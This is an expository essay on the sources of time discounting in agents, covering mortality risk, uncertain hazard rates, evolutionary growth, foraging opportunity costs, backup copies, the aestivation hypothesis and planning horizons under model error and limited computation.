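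$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(1-h)^t\,r_t$$

This is the discounted return with γ = 1−h. At a daily risk of 5 per cent, berries that will be worth 100 in ten days are worth about 60 now. The calculation is the same whether crows threaten the berries or a hawk threatens the bird. Dasgupta and Maskin trace this explanation of discounting to Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*.

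The formula assumes that the agent knows the risk, can't affect it, and faces the same risk at every step. If the bird can scare off the crows, the risk belongs in the transition probabilities of its decision problem and not in γ. Human mortality risk isn't constant. *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality* (Milevsky, 2011) uses a standard curve on which the annual risk of death is 0.8 per cent at age 65 and 6.7 per cent at 85. Someone who discounted only for mortality would therefore become less patient with age. Their plans would still be time-consistent, because surviving to a given age multiplies the weights on all remaining rewards by the same number.

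A risk of death needn't make people favour the present if they can buy a fair annuity, which pays out only if they are alive. Suppose a woman has 150 coins to spend over two years and a 50 per cent chance of living into the second. Her satisfaction each year grows with the logarithm of what she spends. Without an annuity, she should spend 100 coins in the first year and keep 50 for the second. With one, each coin for the second year costs her half a coin now, so she can spend 100 in both years. Barro and Friedman (1977), in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, prove this in general for a zero interest rate. The chance of survival lowers the value of future spending and its price by the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. Birds can't buy annuities, but copies of a program with a common budget could insure one another in the same way.

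### A risk of unknown size

The blackbird may not know how often crows come. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this kind of ignorance changes the shape of the discount curve. Let λ be the hazard rate, so that a reward survives for $t$ days with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. The agent doesn't know λ, but it starts with an exponential prior of mean $k$, which means that it gives each possible rate the probability density $\frac1k e^{-\lambda/k}$. To find the overall chance of survival, it averages over all the rates:

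$$\int_0^\infty \frac1k e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac1k\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(1/k+t)}\,d\lambda=\frac{1/k}{1/k+t}=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

The first step merges the two exponentials. The second uses the fact that the area under $e^{-c\lambda}$, from zero upwards, is $1/c$. The result is the hyperbolic weight, which falls much more slowly at long delays than a geometric one. With $k$ = 0.1 per day:

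| Delay in days | Weight if the rate is known to be 0.1 | Weight if 0.1 is only the prior mean | Estimated rate once the reward has lasted that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 90 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The riskiest rewards tend to disappear early, so one that has lasted 90 days is probably fairly safe. The agent's estimate of the rate falls from $k$ to $k/(1+kt)$ after time $t$.

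With $k$ = 1, this is the agent whose weights are $1/(1+d)$. It prefers 150 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days, but 100 today to 150 tomorrow. If these are two separate offers, both choices are rational. The extra day in the first offer matters only if the rewards last 30 days, which would be evidence that the risk is low. The agent has no such evidence when choosing between today and tomorrow.

This doesn't justify reversing a plan. Suppose the agent has chosen to wait for the 150, and on day 30 both rewards are still available. Its estimate of the hazard rate is now 1/31, so the 150 due tomorrow is worth 145. That is 1.45 times the 100 available today, the same ratio as on day 0, so the agent should still wait. Dasgupta and Maskin object that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of the reversals that economists want to explain, because an agent that has seen the rewards survive should become more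 patient. This is right if each reward can disappear separately, because the survival of both is then stronger evidence of a low hazard rate, and the ratio rises to 1.48. If a single hazard threatens both rewards, the ratio stays the same.

### Rewards that may come early

Dasgupta and Maskin have their own model, in which changing course can be rational. Fruit may ripen before the expected date. If a crop is worth $V$, is due on day $T$, and has a chance $q$ of ripening on any given earlier day, its expected value on day 0 is

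$$V\left[\int_0^T q\,e^{-rt}\,dt+(1-qT)\,e^{-rT}\right]$$

where $r$ is the rate at which crows arrive. The integral covers early ripening, and the other term covers ripening on time.

Suppose that raspberries worth 8 are due on day 5 and blackberries worth 10 on day 10, and that the bird can watch only one bush at a time. With $r$ = 0.1 and $q$ = 0.08 per day, the values change as follows if nothing has ripened and no crows have come:

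| Day | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 6.9 |

At first the bird should watch the blackberries, which are worth more and might ripen early. Each day without ripe fruit makes early ripening less likely. Such a delay matters less for the raspberries, which are due soon anyway, so by day 3 the bird should switch to them. Switching benefits the bird, and it could have planned from the start to switch if nothing had ripened by then.

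The result depends on an assumption about when early ripening is likely. If the raspberries could ripen early in the first few days but the blackberries couldn't, a few days without fruit would make the raspberries less attractive instead. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals urges that suit typical delays, and that these urges lead to poor choices when the date of a reward is certain.

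### Growth and reproduction

In a population that grows by 2 per cent a year, a chick that hatches in 35 years will make up half as large a share of the population as one that hatches now. Natural selection favours genes that increase their share, so later births count for less. Collins recounts in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference* that the statistician R. A. Fisher compared the growth rate to an interest rate on births.

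Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, combine growth with death. In their model, an individual of age $i$ has $x_i$ offspring on average, and individuals of every age survive to the next period with probability $S$. If the population multiplies by φ each period, then Φ = φ/S satisfies

$$\Phi=x_1+\frac{x_2}{\Phi}+\frac{x_3}{\Phi^2}+\dots$$

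One birth now adds as much to a gene's long-run share as Φ births one period later. The evolved discount rate is therefore ln Φ, the sum of the population's growth and death rates.

For example, suppose that each individual has one offspring at age 1 and two at age 2, then stops. The equation becomes Φ = 1 + 2/Φ, so Φ = 2, and delaying a birth by one period halves its value. The survival rate doesn't appear in this calculation. If half of all individuals survive each period, the population stays the same size. If 90 per cent survive, it grows by 80 per cent a period. In both cases, births lose half their value with each period of delay, because the faster growth exactly offsets the lower death rate.

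In Yaari's model, a lower risk of death makes a single agent more patient. But if the risk falls for the whole population, the evolved discount rate stays the same, because each individual is more likely to live long enough to breed later but its rivals multiply faster in the meantime.

The evolved rate can also be negative. If individuals have on average 0.1 offspring at age 1 and 0.5 at age 2, Φ is 0.76, so a birth one period later is worth 1.3 births now. This is because the population is shrinking, so each later birth makes up a larger share of it. In a stable or growing population, the rate is positive as long as some members die.

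These models apply to births. To extend them to food or money, Robson and Samuelson assume that people evolved preferences for such things according to how they affected reproduction in the distant past. The predicted discount rate then seems too low. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that hunter-gatherers' annual risk of death ranged from 1 per cent at age ten to 4 per cent at sixty, and that human populations hardly grew on average over two million years, but studies of people today have found discount rates as high as 12 to 20 per cent a year.

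Disasters that strike everyone at once could explain part of the gap. Suppose a population grows by 2 per cent in ordinary years, but each year has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills 86 per cent of its members, whatever their age. Its long-run growth is about zero, while the catastrophes add only 0.9 percentage points to the average annual death rate. Because the catastrophes hit every family equally, they don't change the relative value of early and late births, so individuals should still discount for the 2 per cent growth of ordinary years. The discount rate is therefore about 1.1 points higher than one calculated from long-run growth and the average death rate, but catastrophes of this size would not raise it to 12 per cent.

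Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, derives a discount rate from kinship. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so when a parent gives something up to benefit the child a generation later, at the same age, natural selection is neutral only if the child gains twice what the parent gave up. This assumes a population of constant size. The resulting discount rate is ln 2, or 0.69, per generation, and Rogers predicted a long-term real interest rate of about 2 per cent a year. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a paper of the same title, accept the basic approach but reject the prediction, because it relies on a kind of transfer from parents to children that need not occur in equilibrium.

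The factor of two also depends on sexual reproduction. A bacterium that divides, or a program that copies itself exactly, passes on all of its genes or code, so its descendants' rewards need no discount for kinship.

### Lost opportunities

Waiting also costs an agent whatever else it could be doing, and this cost depends partly on the agent's body. The marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, shows how. If a forager has collected $G(t)$ units of food after $t$ minutes in a patch, and the next patch is τ minutes away, it should leave when

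$$G'(t)=\frac{G(t)}{t+\tau}$$

The left-hand side is its current rate of intake, and the right-hand side is its average rate, including travel.

For example, let $G(t)=20t/(t+2)$, so that a patch never yields more than 20 units. The best time to stay is then $\sqrt{2\tau}$ minutes. A bird that takes eight minutes to reach the next patch should stay for four and averages 1.1 units a minute. A bird that flies four times as fast should stay for two minutes and averages 2.5. The faster bird gives up more than twice as much for each minute it waits, although both live in the same wood, so better hardware can make an agent less willing to wait.

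A forager that waits loses a fixed amount per minute rather than a fixed percentage of the reward, so waiting affects small rewards more than large ones. If a minute is worth 4 units, the forager should take 10 units now over 13 in a minute, but should wait a minute for 130 rather than take 100 now. An agent that discounts by a constant γ would make the same choice in both cases. Dasgupta and Maskin mention this effect of reward size as an advantage of the explanation, because experiments have found that animals and people discount larger rewards less.

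The theorem assumes that each patch yields less and less over time and that the forager knows the average for its environment. According to *Optimal foraging*, by Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov, foraging models usually use energy as the currency for measuring efficiency and assume that fitness depends on that efficiency. Dasgupta and Maskin find it unclear how maximising a rate fits with the more usual aim of maximising a total. The two aims agree for a forager with a long, fixed amount of time, because its total is roughly the rate multiplied by that time.

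*A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* treats the exploration-exploitation dilemma as a choice between present and future reward, since exploring takes time and may lead to something better. The two problems do overlap, but Charnov's forager already knows the average yield of the other patches, so it has nothing to learn.

### Repair, backup and clock speed

An annual risk of loss of 1 per cent gives an effective horizon of about 100 years, and a risk of 0.01 per cent gives about 10,000. In both cases the discount factor is $γ = 1−h$, where $h$ is the annual risk of loss. An agent's body affects $h$, and sometimes a small change in the body changes $h$ a lot.

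Suppose a program has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, which gives it a horizon of 100 years. If its owner keeps two copies in different places and replaces either one as soon as it fails, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.01 per cent, and the horizon lengthens to 10,000 years.

With a fixed number of copies, all of them will still fail together eventually. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, asked how fast the number must grow to avoid this. If each copy has an annual risk μ and there are $N(t)$ copies in year $t$, the chance of surviving for ever is

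$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-\mu^{N(t)}\bigr)$$

which is above zero if the yearly risks $\mu^{N(t)}$ add up to a finite number. They prove that logarithmic growth can be enough. With μ = 0.01, the owner could keep one copy for the first nine years, two until year 99, three until year 999, and so on, adding one each time the program's age reaches another power of ten. The program then has a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever, with only seven copies in its millionth year.

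For this program, even the most distant reward has a weight of 0.9. Its expected total reward can be infinite, so it needs a criterion used without discounting, such as average reward.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Sandberg and Armstrong expect that risks common to all copies, such as a fault in the system that replaces them, would soon matter more than coincidental failures. With a constant shared risk of one in 100,000 a year, adding copies cannot extend the horizon beyond 100,000 years. *AGI and lock-in* argues that institutions based on artificial general intelligence could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Such an institution would need an average shared risk below about one in a trillion a year to have a good chance of lasting a trillion years.

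A software agent might also shorten the delay it experiences by running more slowly. Suppose it really does prefer earlier rewards, with γ = 0.99 for each year it experiences. At normal speed, a reward 1,000 years away has a weight of 0.00004. If the agent runs a thousand times more slowly until then, it experiences only one year and the weight is 0.99. Slowing down doesn't reduce the risk of destruction, which accumulates in calendar time. It also makes sense only if the agent has little else to do.

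### Waiting for the universe to cool

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) apply this reasoning to an advanced civilisation that wants to do as much computing as possible. They argue that it should store its energy and wait for more than a trillion years. They suggest this may be why astronomers have seen no aliens.

The argument starts from Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ takes at least

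$$E=k_BT\ln 2$$

of energy, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Some computations are reversible and avoid this cost in principle, but a computer still has to erase bits when it corrects errors or clears memory. At the present temperature of the cosmic background radiation, about 3 degrees above absolute zero, one joule can erase at most $3.5\times10^{22}$ bits. The universe is expanding and the radiation is cooling. In about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature will reach a floor of $2.67\times10^{-30}$ degrees, where the same joule could erase about $10^{30}$ times as many bits.

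Without the floor, waiting a little longer would always be better, and the civilisation could put off using its energy for ever. Once it starts, it should run slowly, because a computer gets hotter as it uses more power. When the computer's own heat determines its temperature, using energy 10,000 times more slowly increases the total number of erasures tenfold.

Energy here has a negative discount rate, since a joule is worth more later than now. But a factor of $10^{30}$ over 1.4 trillion years is a gain of about one part in 20 billion a year, so waiting the whole time is worthwhile only if the civilisation's annual risk of loss, plus any other discounting, is lower than that. At a risk of one in a billion a year, its chance of surviving the wait would be about $e^{-1400}$. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a mature civilisation would have reduced its risks to a minimum, and that it could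 hibernate.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept Landauer's principle but not the conclusion. To erase a bit, a computer has to move entropy, or disorder, somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues assume the entropy must go into the background radiation. But the universe is full of things that aren't yet in equilibrium and can absorb entropy, such as a hot body next to a cold one. The amount they can absorb is called negentropy, and one bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of error at any temperature.

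Take two equal blocks at 300 and 100 degrees above absolute zero, each of which needs one joule to warm by one degree. An ideal engine running between them can power erasures until both are at 200 degrees. Their combined entropy has then risen by

$$\ln\frac{200^2}{300\times100}=0.29\text{ joules per degree}$$

which is enough for $3\times10^{22}$ erasures. The temperature of the background doesn't appear in this sum, so a civilisation gains nothing by leaving the blocks for a trillion years.

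Patience does pay once everything within reach is at the same temperature. The only remaining resource is then the difference between this matter and the cooling background. If the matter has temperature $T_R$ and heat capacity $C$, the number of possible erasures is

$$N=\frac{C}{k_B\ln2}\left(\frac{T_R}{T}-1-\ln\frac{T_R}{T}\right)$$

The bracket is 0.31 at a background temperature of half $T_R$ and 992 at a thousandth of $T_R$. A civilisation that uses every small temperature difference as soon as it appears gets almost nothing after the first round, because halving the temperature step doubles the number of rounds but quarters the yield of each.

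Even then, Bennett and colleagues argue, the civilisation could trap some of the radiation in an insulated container and use that as its cold body. It would have a reason to wait only after taking control of all the matter it could reach. They see the cooling of the universe as a reason to expand. They warn that their model leaves out much of the physics of an expanding universe, so it is unclear whether waiting would help even at that stage. Their objection to waiting now is stronger, because it depends only on today's universe being far from equilibrium.

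They also point out that running a computer faster creates more entropy per operation, while running it slowly lets more errors build up. So if negentropy is the scarce resource, each kind of hardware has a best speed.

### Environment, substrate and the lowest possible rate

Most parts of the exchange rate between now and later depend on both the environment and the substrate.

| Part of the rate | Depends on the environment through | Depends on the substrate through | Zero or negative when |
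|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of loss | predators, accidents, shared disasters | repair and backup | the remaining risk is zero |
| Population growth and death | food and crowding | fertility, lifespan, exactness of copying | nobody dies and numbers are constant, or births are too few |
| Lost opportunities | the other rewards on offer | speed of travel and action | the agent has nothing else to do |
| Energy cost of erasing bits | temperature differences within reach | error rate and operating speed | a joule can erase as many bits later, or more |

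Risk and growth can also have opposite effects on when to spend a resource. An agent with a 1 per cent annual risk of loss should still postpone spending a resource that grows by 3 per cent a year, because it can expect to have about 1.02 times as much after a year.

None of these models guarantees a positive discount rate for every optimiser. Sandberg and Armstrong note that any finite being has some chance of destruction, if only from a random fluctuation. But if that chance keeps falling fast enough, the total risk over all future time stays below 100 per cent and the average yearly rate approaches zero. The logic of choice does not rule this out, but physics may, because the matter that stores an agent's copies may not be stable for ever.

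## Bounded agents and the choice of planning horizon

An agent that faces no danger and values early and late rewards equally may still do better if it plans as though it discounted later rewards. It has to predict the results of its actions, and its predictions usually get worse the further ahead it looks. Giving distant rewards less weight makes it rely less on its worst predictions.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 2 now or go through a gate. One time in ten, the gate leads to a garden that yields 1 at every later step. Otherwise it leads nowhere. The agent's true discount factor is γ = 0.9, so a garden is worth 9 and the gate is worth 0.9. The agent should take the 2, but it doesn't know the odds. It has tried three such gates before and estimates the odds from how often it found a garden. There is a 27 per cent chance that it found at least one, in which case it values the gate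 at 3 or more and wrongly goes through it.

If it plans with γ = 0.5 instead, it values a garden at only 1, so it takes the 2 whatever it has seen. That is a mistake if gardens are common. When half of all gates lead to a garden, the gate is really worth 4.5. An agent that plans with γ = 0.5 always takes the 2 instead, while one that plans with γ = 0.9 does so only if all three earlier gates led nowhere, which happens 12.5 per cent of the time.

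More experience makes the longer horizon safer. After 30 gates, the agent that plans with γ = 0.9 makes the wrong choice less than 3 per cent of the time when gardens are rare.

### Planning with a model learned from few data

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor, $\gamma_{\mathrm{eval}}$, is part of the problem and determines how good a policy really is. The guidance discount factor, $\gamma$, is a setting in the planner. The agent estimates the transition probabilities from its data and finds the policy that would be best if those estimates were exact and $\gamma$ were the true discount factor.

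Jiang and colleagues compare the danger of planning too far ahead with an inaccurate model to overfitting in statistics, where a very flexible curve passes through every data point but predicts new points badly. A planner chooses from a set of policies, and the larger the set, the more likely it is that a poor policy looks best by luck. They prove that the discount factor, γ, controls the size of this set. When γ = 0 and there are no ties, the only policy that can be optimal, whatever the transition probabilities, is the one that takes the highest immediate reward in each state.

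Raising γ never removes a policy from the set. If a policy is optimal in some world for an impatient agent, it is also optimal for a more patient agent in a slower version of that world, where each action has an added chance of leaving the state unchanged. For γ close enough to 1, the set contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. With two actions and ten states, the set contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

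The planning loss is the most that the agent can lose, from any starting state, by following its chosen policy instead of the truly best one. If the agent has $n$ samples of each action in each state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\mathrm{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\mathrm{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

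where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first part is the loss from using the wrong discount factor, which the agent would suffer even with a perfect model. It grows as the horizon gets shorter. The second part comes from errors in the model, and it grows as the horizon gets longer.

The trade-off is easier to see in terms of the effective horizon, $h=1/(1-\gamma)$. The first part is then $R_{\max}$ times the difference between the true horizon and $h$, while the second grows at least as fast as $h^2/\sqrt n$. If we count every possible policy at every γ, the best $h$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so four times as much data justifies a horizon twice as long. With ten states, two actions, rewards of at most 1, $\gamma_{\mathrm{eval}}$ = 0.99 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound gives:

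| Samples of each action in each state | Planning horizon with the lowest bound | Guidance γ | Loss is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 steps | 0.67 | 98 |
| 10,000 | 10 steps | 0.90 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 30 steps | 0.97 | 85 |
| 1,000,000 | 96 steps | 0.99 | 52 |

These guarantees are very weak, since no policy can lose more than 100 here. The bound is more useful for explaining why the best horizon grows with the amount of data.

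Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern with much less data. They generated 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and $\gamma_{\mathrm{eval}}$ = 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. The average best guidance γ rose with the amount of data but stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of two or three steps instead of 100. The planner solved each estimated model exactly, so a shortage of computing power can't explain the result.

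But short-sighted planners do well on random problems like these, because each action leads at random to one of five states, so a choice made now has little effect on where the agent will be several steps later. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study which features of a problem limit the loss from shallow planning when the model is accurate. One is how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. If it can't change them at all, planning with γ = 0 loses nothing. In a maze, where one wrong turn can lead to a long detour, an agent with a two-step horizon could do very badly.

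An agent doesn't know the true problem, so it can't calculate its best γ directly. Jiang and colleagues suggest cross-validation, in which the agent divides its data into three parts, plans with two, and tests the policy on a model built from the third. In their experiments, this came close to the best fixed γ for every amount of data.

### Errors in estimated values

A program can have an exact model and still benefit from a lower discount factor, γ. Petrik and Scherrer give the example of Tetris, whose rules are fully known, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*. Tetris has too many board positions to list, so the program estimates the value of a position from a few features of the board. The natural choice is γ = 1, because a line removed late in the game adds as much to the score as one removed early. The program removed about 4,000 lines per game with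 γ = 1, and just over 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88.

Standard error bounds offer one explanation for why lowering γ can help, since the part of the bound due to poor value estimates shrinks quickly as γ falls. But Petrik and Scherrer show that these bounds can overstate the true error up to a thousandfold at γ = 0.999, so they propose another explanation. In Tetris, a line has ten squares and each piece supplies four, so the program earns a reward by removing a line at most once every 2.5 pieces on average, while its value estimates can be wrong after every piece. Lowering γ therefore reduces the accumulated error by more than it distorts the value of the rewards. This explanation applies mainly to tasks where rewards are rare.

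Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show exactly what a lower γ does to the estimates in temporal-difference learning, a common method. When the program moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and gets reward $r$, it adjusts its estimate $V(s)$ in proportion to the error $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$. Let $\gamma_e$ be the higher, true discount factor. Multiplying the error by $\gamma_e/\gamma$ and rearranging gives

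$$\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}\bigl[r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\bigr]=\Bigl[\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}r+\gamma_e V(s')-V(s)\Bigr]-\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{\gamma}V(s)$$

The first bracket on the right is the ordinary error at the true discount factor, with slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls the estimate towards zero. For $\gamma_e$ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, rewards are 10 per cent larger and the pull is a tenth of the current estimate. Statisticians call this kind of pull regularisation and use it to prevent overfitting.

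The program applies the pull only in states in its data, so it corrects the estimates least in the states it has seen least. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a low γ to help more when the data cover all states evenly, and their tests on small grids confirmed this. A low γ also helped more when data were scarce and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid. On simulated robots, a γ of about 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps of experience, and lower values generally worked better with fewer steps, although results differed widely between tasks.

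On the grids, an ordinary penalty on large estimates worked about as well as a lower γ. This suggests that the agent benefited from being cautious about its estimates, and that a short horizon was only one way to make it cautious.

### Poor sensors and long runs

An agent can also forecast poorly because it can't see its situation clearly. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, trained programs to balance a pole on a moving cart, with five values of γ and three levels of sensor noise. With perfect sensors, the highest value, 0.98, gave the best results. With moderate noise, some programs with lower values did better. With heavy noise, no program learned the task.

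Lefebvre and Durand also took random problems with ten states and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. The γ above which the best policy stops changing tended to fall as the agent could distinguish fewer states. When all ten states looked the same, γ = 0 was enough. However, their calculation assumes that each hidden state behind an observation is always equally likely, whereas a real agent's actions can affect which hidden states it is usually in. If an action gives a high immediate reward but tends to leave the agent in poor states, the calculation will leave out the later loss of reward and make γ = 0 look better than it is.

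A shorter horizon can also do harm on some tasks. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained programs to control a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly mutates and combines candidate solutions. The algorithm had to solve OneMax, a puzzle in which it searches for a hidden string of bits and learns only how many bits of each guess are correct. The program chose how many candidates to produce at each step. The best rule known from theory is to produce about $\sqrt{n/(n-f)}$ candidates when $f$ of $n$ bits are correct. For a string of 100 bits, that is 2 candidates when 75 bits are correct and 10 when 99 are.

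Conventional discounting consistently lowered performance when some runs were much longer than others. A horizon of 100 steps covers all of an 80-step run but only a small part of a 5,000-step run. Setting γ to 1 solved this problem for a double deep Q-network but not for proximal policy optimisation, because the latter's learning signal varied too much. Simulating the puzzle takes little compute, so the programs could collect plenty of data, which may be why a low γ was less useful here than in the experiments with small datasets.

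The best horizon may also vary within a single task. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how quickly its model's errors build up around each state, and looks further ahead where the model is more accurate. It learned more efficiently than agents using several standard methods.

A planner can also check its forecasts. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that many planning programs aim for intermediate states that their own models generated but that they can't reach. Adding a learned check that rejects such targets significantly improved several kinds of planner. Rejecting bad forecasts reduces the need to ignore distant ones.

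### Patient agents with noisy forecasts

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) applies a similar idea to people. It shows that a perfectly patient agent can behave as if it discounted the future, because it is less certain about events that are further away.

Suppose an agent wants to know how much it will enjoy some future event, whose true value is $u$. Before thinking about this particular event, it expects values like $u$ to follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance $\sigma_u^2$. It then imagines the event and gets a noisy impression, $s=u+\text{noise}$. The noise is zero on average, and its variance, $t\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, grows in proportion to the delay $t$. By Bayes' rule, the agent's best estimate is

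$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid s]=\mu+D(t)(s-\mu),\qquad D(t)=\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+t\sigma_\varepsilon^2}=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

with $k=\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_u^2$. The noisier the impression, the more the agent relies on its prior mean μ. If μ is zero, its estimate of an event worth $u$ is $D(t)\,u$ on average. It therefore acts as if it discounted by the hyperbolic weight $1/(1+kt)$, the same curve that Sozou derived from an unknown hazard rate.

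The hyperbolic shape depends on how fast the noise grows. If the ratio of the noise variance to $\sigma_u^2$ is $e^{\rho t}-1$, then $D(t)=e^{-\rho t}$, which is ordinary discounting with a constant γ. If the noise is the same at every delay, $D$ is constant and the agent doesn't favour early rewards.

Like the agents Strotz studied, this one may plan to wait for a larger reward but take a smaller one when it becomes available. By then it sees the smaller reward clearly but is still unsure about the larger one. Strotz's agents would give something up to commit themselves to their earlier plan, but this one has no reason to, because its later estimates are more accurate.

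A patient agent with noisy forecasts can overvalue a delayed reward, which discounting would never do. If μ is 50 and $D$ is 0.5, the agent values a reward of 20 at 35 on average. Better forecasts also make it look more patient, although its preferences stay the same. It looks impatient because it relies partly on its prior to make up for poor forecasts. If it ignored the prior and trusted its forecasts, it wouldn't discount on average, but it would choose badly more often.

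This makes it harder to explain why an animal or a program favours early rewards. It might really prefer them, face a risk of losing later ones, or be unable to predict later ones accurately.

### The cost of looking ahead

An agent with a perfect model may not have time to use it. If there are $b$ actions at each step and every action has a single known result, checking all possible sequences of $H$ actions takes about $b^H$ evaluations. With three actions, looking ten steps ahead takes about 59,000 evaluations, or 0.06 seconds at a million evaluations per second. Looking twenty steps ahead takes about 3.5 billion evaluations, or almost an hour at the same speed. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about six steps further in the same time.

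The number is much higher when the results are uncertain. If each of the three actions could lead to any of 1,000 states, looking just three steps ahead would take $(3\times1{,}000)^3$, or 27 billion, evaluations. In 2002 the computer scientists Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published a method called sparse sampling, which tries only a few random results of each action and averages them. With ten samples per action, the count falls to $(3\times10)^3$, or 27,000, regardless of the number of states. But the horizon is still an exponent, so looking ten steps ahead with the same number of samples would take about 590 trillion evaluations.

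A more patient agent needs to look further ahead to reach the same accuracy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after step $H$ is worth at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. To get this bound below 0.1, an agent with γ = 0.9 has to look 44 steps ahead, and one with γ = 0.99 has to look 688. Even with only three actions available at each step, neither could check every sequence over that distance.

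Jiang and colleagues tested how far ahead a planner should look when its computation is limited. They used UCT, a method that simulates possible futures from the current state, on a problem whose episodes usually last hundreds of steps. They allowed 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision and varied the depth of each simulation up to about 20 steps. The planner always collected the most reward at an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. Looking too far ahead spread the simulations over so many possible futures that the planner learned little about any of them.

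### Deciding what to think about

Before acting, an agent can consider whether more thinking is worthwhile. Suppose it has a sure option worth 5 and another that is equally likely to be worth 9 or −1. On present information, it should take the sure option. A calculation would reveal the value of the other option, but the delay would reduce the agent's reward by 1. Half the time the agent would then switch and gain 4, so the calculation raises the average reward by 2, or by 1 after subtracting the loss from the delay.

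This net gain is the value of the computation. If the uncertain option were worth either 6 or 2, the average gain would be only 0.5, so the agent should take the 5 without calculating. If it were worth either 4.5 or 3.5, the calculation would be wasted because the agent would take the 5 either way.

The agent has the same kind of problem as the bird that considers crossing the valley. Both give something up for information that may improve a later choice, though the agent gives up time rather than a visit to a patch. UCT treats the choice of what to simulate next as a bandit problem, and uses an upper-confidence-bound rule to divide its simulations between promising actions and ones it has rarely tried.

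An agent loses no reward when a simulated action turns out badly, so it need not avoid simulating poor actions. An agent with unlimited free computing, like AIXI, wouldn't have to choose what to think about, but it would still have to explore the world.

Working out whether a computation is worth doing is itself a computation, so an agent that checked before every computation, including the checks, would never act. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoid this regress by judging the agent's program as a whole. They call a program bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. Such a program can follow a crude rule about when to stop thinking, which a designer or natural selection may have found in advance.

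For example, suppose that a plan made by looking $H$ steps ahead earns $10(1-0.5^H)$ units, that a slow machine needs $0.01\times3^H$ seconds to make it, and that each second of delay loses 1 unit. Among programs that always look the same number of steps ahead, the best is:

| Machine | Best planning depth | Reward after the cost of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 steps | 8.6 |
| 1,000 times faster | 7 steps | 9.9 |

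The environment and preferences are the same in both rows, so the difference in planning depth comes only from the hardware. The faster machine gets a better result, but running a thousand times faster lets it plan only three steps further ahead.

### Limits that apply to every physical agent

Every physical agent has finite memory, energy and time, so there are always decision problems too large for it to solve, but some agents can still plan over long horizons. A pocket calculator can use the formula for a geometric series to compare two payment schemes over an endless future. When there are few states, dynamic programming also avoids exponential growth in computation, because it calculates each state's value once instead of repeating the work for every route that leads there. These limits affect an agent's choice only if the problem is large enough, or the data are scarce enough, for the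 agent to reach them.

An embedded agent, one that is part of the world it plans in, can't avoid some ignorance of that world. If its memory has $n$ bits and the whole world, including that memory, has $n + 10$ bits, then each memory state corresponds on average to 1,024 world states. The agent can't represent all the differences between them, however its memory works. It may not need to, because many details of the world have no effect on its rewards.

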